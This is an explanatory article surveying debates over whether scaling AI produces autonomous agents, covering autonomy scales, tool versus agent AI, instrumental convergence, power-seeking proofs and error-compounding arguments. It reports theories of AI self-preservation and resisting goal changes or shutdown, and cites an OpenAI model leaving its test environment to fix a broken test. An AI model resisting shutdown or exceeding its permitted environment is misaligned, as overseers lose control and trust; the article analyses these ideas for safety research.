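# Does scaling AI lead to autonomous systems? The disagreement among researchers, and how surveys and forecasts frame it

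## What "scaling" and "autonomy" mean in this disagreement

Since about 2018, AI developers have improved language models mainly by scaling them, which means using more computing power, more data, larger models and, more recently, more computation each time a model answers. Researchers disagree about whether scaling also makes AI systems autonomous, in the broad sense of acting without human direction. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from differences in what the two words mean. In 2026, "scaling" includes kinds of training that played little part in 2020. "Autonomy" can refer to how long a system works without help, whether it has aims of its own, or what people let it do unsupervised.

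### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, and an algorithm adjusts them whenever the network mispredicts the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

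The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text. Developers make it useful through post-training. They fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can check the result, as with a maths problem or code that must pass tests, the model can practise extensively without human graders.

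RL can also reward a whole chain of actions instead of a single response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, contrasts this agentic training with tuning a model on single responses. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess puzzles, which are a small example of how this works. The model plays a move, the environment checks it and plays the opponent's move, and this repeats until the puzzle ends. The reward is 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise, so a model that gets the first three moves right and the fourth wrong receives 0.

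After this training, the model is still a program that takes in text and puts out text. It can act because of a scaffold (or harness), which is ordinary software that people write around it. If the model outputs a request to run some tests, the scaffold runs them, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. This cycle continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the scaffold stops the cycle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Most people now use "agent" to mean a model in such a loop, with tools and a goal that usually comes from a user.

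The field has no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools.

### What developers scale

In 2020, scaling meant increasing pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord dates this kind of scaling to 2018–2023 and credits much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. The scaling hypothesis, that continued scaling would eventually produce human-level AI, drew much of its support from this progress.

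Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL added about 1% to the computing power used for pretraining in the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. By July 2025, a chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model used about as much computing power for RL as for pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5 and put its effort into post-training.

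Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. Tracking pretraining loss alone would not have revealed that gain.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make reinforcement learning (RL) as predictable as pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics chip) to develop a training recipe whose results at large compute budgets they could extrapolate from smaller runs. The curve they fitted is S-shaped and levels off at a maximum pass rate, so past some point more RL of the same kind improves the pass rate very little.

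Developers can also scale the computation a model uses when it answers. Ord calculates from charts published by OpenAI and others that a 100-fold increase in this computation often raises a benchmark score from about 20% to 80%, while reinforcement learning (RL) training has to grow 10,000-fold to do the same. But a developer pays for training once and for the computation behind every answer. Ord concluded in November 2025 that cheap growth in RL was nearly over. Epoch AI replied that there is little data behind the RL trend and that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly.

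*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes between models by how they respond to extra computation. Some improve only up to the most computation they used on any one task in training. Some more recent models keep improving past that point, as a system that has to work for a week would probably need to do.

Pretraining hasn't stopped either. Ord wrote in 2025 that it had stalled, but OpenAI has since published measurements of how well its models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, predict code they have not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation that base models are still getting better at prediction. The measurements are ordered by date, so they don't separate the effect of more computing power from that of better data and methods.

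The kinds of scaling also interact. Shen's group pretrained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, and found that pretraining loss predicted performance after RL. The best share of the budget for RL rose as the total budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. These models were very small and played chess, with one check on maths, so the percentages may not apply to commercial systems. But if the gains from RL depend on pretraining, nobody can neatly credit a result to either one alone.

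This has changed what "scale alone" means. In 2020, it was bold to claim that scale alone would produce autonomous systems, because it meant that a large enough text predictor would become a system that acts. Someone who makes the same claim in 2026 may include in "scale" reinforcement learning on long tasks, in environments that engineers built for models to practise acting. If agentic training counts as scale, it is much less surprising that scale produces agents, and a sceptic from 2020 and an enthusiast from 2026 could both be right.

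Even people looking at the same chart disagree about what caused a gain. Top scores on one widely used capability index began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models show a similar acceleration in late 2025, which some observers attribute to coding agents speeding up AI development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger asks why the cause isn't simply that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later.

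### Three senses of autonomy

A company that sells accounting software might ask a coding agent to move its billing code to a new database, a job that would take a skilled programmer a week.

The agent can work unaided, at least on this job, if it can complete the move without a person stepping in, even when the tests fail for no obvious reason. Researchers measure this ability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

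If the agent pursued its own goals, it would choose the project itself. It might settle on a new database that nobody asked for, or on something the company doesn't want at all, and work towards that. In a milder version, the agent does its assigned job but also has an aim that nobody gave it, such as staying switched on.

The people around the agent decide what it has permission to do. The company can require a programmer to approve every change, or let the agent publish to customers without review.

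Each of these can occur without the others. An agent might finish the database move overnight but take on only the work it is given and need human approval before anything goes live. A weak system could start a project of its own inside a sealed test environment and fail at it within an hour. A system can also have permission to act alone without having skill or aims of its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

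Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can be given very different levels of permission. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, rates its autonomy anywhere from L1 to L4. In plan mode it is much like a chatbot, while with automatic approval switched on it takes many steps without asking. By default it can read files but needs a user's approval to edit them or run commands. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the agent can also run unattended in the cloud, publish web pages, schedule its own future work and delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself. In one mode, a program called a classifier, rather than a person, judges which actions are acceptable and approves them. An agent that schedules its own future work is not choosing its own goals if that work serves a task that a user set.

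The three can occur separately, but they are related. People will tend to give more permission to a system that makes fewer mistakes, and an agent with aims of its own can't do much to achieve them unless it is competent. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether more ability tends to lead to more permission and to aims of the system's own.

### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation by level long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use.

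In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", a framework that divides artificial general intelligence into levels instead of setting a single threshold. It grades performance, from roughly that of an unskilled person to better than every human, and generality, the range of tasks a system can do. It rates autonomy on a separate scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that autonomy in this framework describes how people and the system interact and is not a condition for reaching any level of performance. Greater capability makes the higher autonomy levels feasible, but designers still choose among them.

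Later proposals grade autonomy by different criteria. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels. Feng's group grades by the user's role, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, by who decides on each action. For programming, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) sets out five levels based on how people and AI divide authority.

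| Scale | What it grades | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Levels of AGI" | The AI's role in joint work | No AI: a person does everything | Fully autonomous AI |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the system does without oversight | A single automated task | Every task, with no oversight or control |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Operator, who does the planning | Observer, with only an emergency off-switch |
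| OECD | Who decides on an action | The system recommends and a person decides | The system acts with no human involvement |

Feng and colleagues make the strongest case for treating autonomy as separate from capability. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and vary only the agent's design. The request is for a report on generative AI's economic impact in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. At level 3, the agent plans the research and asks for the user's preferences as it works. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only shut it off while it works.

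Other researchers define autonomy as ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of task at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. Under this definition, greater capability brings autonomy automatically, because a model that handles more complex tasks counts as more autonomous.

The test that Feng's group proposes also partly measures capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help step by step until it passes. The least help that suffices sets the agent's level. But an agent may need help because it is weak or because its makers told it to ask, and the level doesn't distinguish the two.

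None of the scales in the table measures whether a system has goals of its own. Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour separately from autonomy. Feng and colleagues do the same with the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which they call "agency". A high score on one of these scales is therefore not evidence that a system has goals nobody assigned it.

### Where AI stands in December 2026, and the main camps

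In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that most experts agreed AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently. That is now out of date, because agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and some coding agents can run unattended. Fully autonomous agents, the highest level on these scales, were not yet in operation when Lassiter and Bent surveyed the field in September.

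The camps below partly answer different questions, and one person can belong to several. The camps concerned with ability come first, then those concerned with goals and permission.

- Believers in the scaling hypothesis expect larger training runs, with modest technical additions, to be enough for human-level AI, long unaided work included.
- A camp that Shen and colleagues associate with arguments for an "era of experience" expects new ability to come from RL on the results of a system's own actions, more than from further human text.
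- Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, hold that scaling a single model is not enough and that coordinated systems of specialised agents are necessary.
- Sceptics of current methods think something is missing that more computation will not supply.
- Proponents of instrumental convergence expect capable agents to seek resources and self-preservation under almost any final goal, so that ability brings unassigned aims with it.
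- Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that developers can make at any level of capability.
- *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues for withholding full permission, on the grounds that risk grows as people hand over control.

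## Arguments over whether capable systems become agents

Well before language models could use tools, people were arguing over whether a very capable AI would have to be an agent. Much of the later debate stems from a 2012 proposal for AI that advises people and never acts.

### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of superhuman AI, for simply assuming that such an AI would be an agent with something to maximise. Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had decided not to recommend the institute. He offered Google Maps as a counterexample, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

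He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, based on the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose either version of the second. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead.

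Karnofsky answered the objections he usually heard. If an AI had to improve itself to become very capable, people could run the process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could list what was missing and people could collect it. He accepted that some people might build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals, but he thought the remedy was security against reckless builders.

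This argument is about permission to act, and also about goals, since Karnofsky thought a tool would have no wants at all. None of its premises concern scale, so if the two steps can be separated, they can be separated at any level of capability.

Karnofsky's idea only partly works for today's language models. A developer can still have the scaffold show the model's request to a person instead of running it. But programmers didn't write the first step, choosing an action, and a trained network contains no list of scored actions that anyone can read off. His hope for a transparent view of the AI's reasoning therefore doesn't apply to these models.

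*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, raises a different problem. If someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than any of the others. The best plan may well be to let the AI do the job, and a tool that answers accurately would recommend that.

### Slow approval and better learning

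Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky found this vague. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern later made a much more detailed case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, drawing mostly on machine-learning papers from the second half of the 2010s. He made two claims, one about economics and one about learning, and either could be true without the other.

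The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, the observation that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a coding agent takes nine minutes to make each change and a programmer takes one minute to approve it. As the agent gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the cycle. An agent ten times faster cuts the cycle from 10 minutes to 1.9, more than half of which is approval. An agent a hundred times faster cuts it to 1.09 minutes, 92% of which is approval.

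Human approval can also make results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that users mostly want the task done for them. Someone who asks for driving directions, for example, would usually prefer to get there without driving.

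This argument is about why people would let an AI act without human approval. It does not depend on scale, since even a simple trading program loses money when it waits for a person, but scaling strengthens it by making the AI faster and more accurate. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

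He also makes a more ambitious claim, that agents will be more intelligent than tools because choosing actions is useful for learning itself. A system can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and what new data to collect.

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, and each example reveals whether one point lies above or below it. With examples drawn at random, the learner needs roughly 1,000 to place the cut-off within a thousandth. If it can pick the points, it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about 10 examples. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form. He also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and superhuman strength only after playing against itself.

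He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act.

The learning claim uses the word "action" too broadly. A network that gives more weight to one part of a sentence is choosing something, but it isn't acting in the world. AlphaGo played its practice games on a simulated board and had no permission to do anything else. The claim therefore supports the conclusion that these techniques make systems more capable, including at working unaided, but it doesn't show that people must give a system access to the world or that the system will want anything. A developer could use all of these techniques in a laboratory and then release a tool.

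The early history of language models also fits poorly with Gwern's claim about learning, because the early gains came from pretraining, in which the model has no control over its training data. The more recent growth in reinforcement learning fits his claim better. He thinks the advantage of agents "probably grows" with more computing power, more data and harder tasks.

Gwern also says he thought agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, only to predict text. But people write about what they want and how they tried to get it, so a good enough predictor of their writing has to model both. This is probably the most direct argument from pretraining scale to agency. However, pretraining gives a model the ability to play an agent when prompted, which is less than having aims of its own.

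### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the main theoretical argument that an AI would have aims nobody assigned it, which neither of Gwern's claims implies. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and their goals from modification, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

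In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) uses his favourite example, a robot whose goal is to play good chess. He reasons that the robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so it should try to prevent that, even if nobody has given it a fear of death.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set the argument out more carefully. For self-preservation it goes roughly like this:

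1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, the agent could make the goal more likely to succeed if it is still around to act.
3. So it has a reason to stay around, even if it places no value on its own survival.
4. Steps 1 to 3 don't depend on what the goal is, so we can expect the same behaviour from agents with very different goals.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's goals. An agent is more likely to pursue its present goal next year if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to resist changes to it. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its goals may matter more than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little need to preserve any particular copy. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of a trading partner, or because part of a goal takes too many resources to store.

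Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but people wouldn't normally call that a drive.

This argument supports the idea that an agent will pursue its own goals, in the milder sense of aims that nobody gave it. Scaling is relevant because it makes systems more capable, and Bostrom holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goal. But the argument applies only to a system that already has a goal, and it doesn't show that a capable system will have one. Karnofsky complained that Omohundro's definition of AI already included having goals. How long the goal lasts also matters. A coding agent whose only goal is to finish moving a database has a reason to keep running until the move is done, but on this argument alone it has no reason to keep running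 afterwards.

### A small proof, and what it covers

Bostrom and Omohundro argued for the claim informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it for a simple mathematical world with a finite number of states and an agent that moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

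They define a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one and averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, it averages 9/10, so by this definition a state has more power when it gives the agent more options, whatever the agent wants.

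*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and then reach either a cherry or an apple. The example assigns any three values, say 10, 5 and 0, to these three outcomes in every possible order.

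| Value of the ghost | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive, take the cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive, take the cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive, take the apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive, take the apple |

Survival is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two outcomes, while death leads to only one. If the living player could reach 999 outcomes, death would be best in one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove the general result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. For most reward functions, the optimal policy avoids states the agent can never leave, and researchers often represent shutdown as such a state.

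"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its theorems only for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. It conjectures, but does not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Its claim about "most" reward functions counts every possible reassignment of rewards equally, whereas developers choose a reward function deliberately and try to choose a good one.

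A more damaging objection is that nobody trains optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that rewarding a network during training doesn't guarantee that the trained network will try to get reward, especially in situations unlike its training. So even a complete list of what optimal policies do could be a poor guide to how a trained model behaves. Turner now thinks that focusing on optimal policies is misleading for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that the 2022 paper is more likely to apply to real training.

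That paper replaces optimality with a weaker condition, "retargetability". A decision procedure takes some setting as input, such as a reward function. It is retargetable towards survival if, whenever a setting leads it to choose death, swapping values around in that setting leads it to choose survival. If several distinct swaps do this for each setting that leads to death, settings that lead to survival are more common by at least that many to one. In one of the paper's examples, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable towards survival.

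Turner and Tadepalli's argument about scale is speculative. They expect more useful training methods to be more retargetable, since a method is useful partly because developers can point it at many different tasks.

However, a procedure that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets the weaker condition, because it survives two times in three. It would be strange to say that this procedure wants to live. The theorem counts the settings that lead to an outcome, which doesn't require the system to have any goals. It gives some reason to expect that a carelessly chosen reward will produce an agent that keeps its options open, but it doesn't show whether rewards that developers choose, test and revise will do the same.

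### Gallow's objection

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants much of what the convergence argument requires. He supposes that a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices we should expect it to make.

He first separates the claim that resources would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them. A billion dollars might help most people get what they want, but it doesn't follow that most people will try to become billionaires, because trying takes time and usually fails. Similarly, more resources might be useful to Sia without being worth the trouble of getting them. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build advanced technology would delay the delivery.

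Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options in a one-off decision. With three or more options, some biases appear, and an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. In one example with three options, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%, which is a modest bias.

In a series of decisions, Sia tends to make choices that leave more choices for later. For example, a game might offer Sia a different prize each day and end when Sia takes one. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia takes the first only one time in five. The reasoning is much like that in the Pac-Man example, and Gallow and Turner agree on this point.

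But a bias towards having more choices can lead Sia to risk death. Gallow changes the game so that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the decisions, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of the possible plans involve playing roulette, so a Sia with random desires is likely to play.

Gallow also finds that Sia will often prefer to keep its present desires, since a future self with different desires would choose worse by its present standards. He regards this as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

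Gallow's argument weakens the link between being rational and having particular aims that nobody assigned. It doesn't depend on scale, because Sia is already as rational as possible. A defender of convergence can reply that real systems won't have random desires. Developers train agents on long tasks, which an agent fails if it loses access to its tools or stops halfway, so training may favour the habits Omohundro predicted. That seems right, but developers can also penalise those habits. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires future systems will have, if they have any. Once both sides drop the assumption of random goals, probably only such work could settle the matter.

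### Designs that leave the agent out

If capable systems don't have to become agents, developers can choose to build ones that aren't, and several people have suggested designs for doing so. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed "comprehensive AI services" in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. The tasks involved in developing new services would also be automated. The collection could do everything that a superintelligent agent could, and keep improving, without any single system having long-term goals.

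Drexler mainly argues that AI systems don't acquire unassigned goals just by becoming more capable. His argument doesn't depend on whether scaling continues. He didn't dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum post, quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The post itself raises the concern that anyone who can build safe, very capable tools can probably build dangerous agents by the same methods.

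Gwern's economic argument also applies, since an agent could manage each handover between services faster than a person could. As of 2026, the market partly fits Drexler's expectations. Companies mostly sell general models rather than specialised services, but they often run these models on bounded tasks, sometimes as many short-lived copies under one coordinating agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and does not act on the world. One part generates theories about how the data came about. The other answers questions by estimating probabilities across all the plausible theories, which should avoid the overconfidence of a system that relies on a single theory. Bengio's group wants to use it for research and as a guardrail that estimates how likely another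 AI's proposed action is to cause harm. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

This proposal depends on scale but reaches the opposite conclusion from the usual argument. The authors expect more computing power to bring the system's probabilities closer to the correct ones, making it both more capable and safer. If they are right, scaling a predictor improves its predictions without giving it goals.

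One difficulty with the Scientist AI proposal is that a short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. The program queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. This changes Karnofsky's second step back to "execute". A Scientist AI might therefore have no aims of its own and still be the most important component of a system that pursues a user's aims very effectively. Its design addresses the worry about unassigned goals much better than the worry about permission.

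Some doubt that developers can choose so freely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. A page on its website, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that engineers can't make an AI a docile tool just by wishing, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. It gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model was pursuing the task it had been set, but by means that nobody expected. This is good evidence of resourcefulness and shows that a developer's intended limits may not hold, but it is weaker evidence of aims that nobody assigned.

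### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus less on AI's design than on the organisations that use it. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A system gains power when people connect it to things and let it act. They expect this to take decades in most of the economy, because firms have to reorganise work around a new technology and regulators restrict its use where mistakes are dangerous.

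They also argue that people can keep control of a system without approving every step. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it, audit it and install automatic cut-offs. They doubt that competition always rewards recklessness, pointing out that self-driving car companies with poor safety records have tended to fall behind.

This argument concerns only permission, so it would hold even if scaling kept raising capability. Gwern's example of military drones is probably the best reply. The United States Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that human control was becoming a formality. An organisation can officially keep a person in charge of oversight long after that person has stopped checking anything.

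Programming is a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because some users already let a classifier approve an agent's actions. But programmers can also give up approving each action more easily than most people, since tests catch many errors and most changes can be undone. Hospitals and power grids have fewer of those safeguards, so agents could act with broad permission in one industry while people in another still approve every step.

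## Arguments over whether scale is enough for long unaided work

People have little reason to let an agent work unsupervised if it can't finish the job. The debate over scaling and long jobs is only about ability. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis expect further scaling to let agents finish such jobs. Most of their critics accept that scaling improves models but think long unaided work needs something scaling won't provide.

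### The case for scale

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve, or scaling law, as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11%. Developers could therefore train small models and estimate fairly well how accurately a much larger one would predict text. But nobody had a comparable law for how long a job an agent could finish.

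Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods using far more computation keep overtaking those systems. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and Sutton describes similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision.

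This essay is an awkward argument for scaling language models, though people often cite it as one. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale without limit, and he wants agents that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered". A model pretrained on human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting human knowledge into AI, and he doubted that they were the right starting point.

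In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected more computing power, better algorithms and "unhobbling" to turn chatbots into agents something like remote colleagues by about 2027. By "unhobbling" he meant removing practical limits on what models can do. He thought GPT-4 was held back because it couldn't use a computer as an employee would, knew little about the user's work, and could reason for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. He estimated that a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of human thought, and millions to several months.

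Developers have since removed many of these limits, and Aschenbrenner was right about the direction. He thought a small amount of RL might be enough to teach models to use long reasoning, but developers have used much more. His forecast is therefore better evidence for scaling in the broad 2026 sense than for scaling pretraining alone.

Some researchers still see no limit to scaling. In a debate with Yann LeCun covered by the news site The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produces complex results. Brown pointed to models that solve olympiad problems absent from their training data, and he expected capabilities to keep improving with more data and computing power.

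### Compounding errors

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known mathematical argument that scale is not enough for long unaided work. A language model writes one token at a time. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concludes that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

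The same calculation works for the steps of a job. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *t* steps right with probability *p*ᵗ. Setting *p*ᵗ = *s* and solving for *t* gives the length of the longest job it can finish with success rate *s*, which is *t* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
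| 90% | 7 | 2 | Under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Pessimists hold an agent's accuracy per step fixed and consider longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. A user who needs 99% success can trust it with only one step.

Optimists point out that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement but lets an agent do jobs ten times longer at the same success rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate the step accuracy an agent needs for the length of its jobs to keep doubling. At 50% success, it needs about 98.9% for 64 steps, 99.5% for 128 and 99.7% for 256. On a benchmark of short tasks, progress would appear to flatten even though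 the agent's jobs were doubling in length each time.

The formula alone can't settle the argument. LeCun uses it to show what happens as jobs get longer at a fixed error rate, while Sinha's group asks how long a job can get at a fixed success rate as the error rate falls. When errors are rare, doubling the length of the job at the same success rate requires halving the error rate, so the disagreement depends on how much more computing power each halving takes. If error rates fell only as slowly as loss did in Kaplan's measurements, one halving would take about a million times more. If ten times more were enough, developers could achieve several halvings. Step errors aren't the same as loss, and developers also reduce them through RL and longer reasoning, so the actual increase needed could be far less than a millionfold.

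### When mistakes can be repaired

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a system that never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

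The assumption that errors are permanent seems the weakest of the three. A coding agent that writes a faulty line can run the tests, see the failure and fix the line. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage. Its horizon at 50% success rises from 69 steps to about 693, ignoring the extra steps that the repairs take. Teaching an agent to catch and fix its mistakes can therefore help as much as cutting its error rate tenfold.

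Miranda also describes a model in which a system can go off track and get back on. If it goes off track with probability 1% at each step and, once off, gets back on with probability 10%, it is on track 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%, of the time in the long run. That figure is the same after a thousand steps as after a hundred, so the chance of being on track no longer shrinks exponentially toward zero. Miranda suggests testing which model better fits the success rates of real systems that have a checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof.

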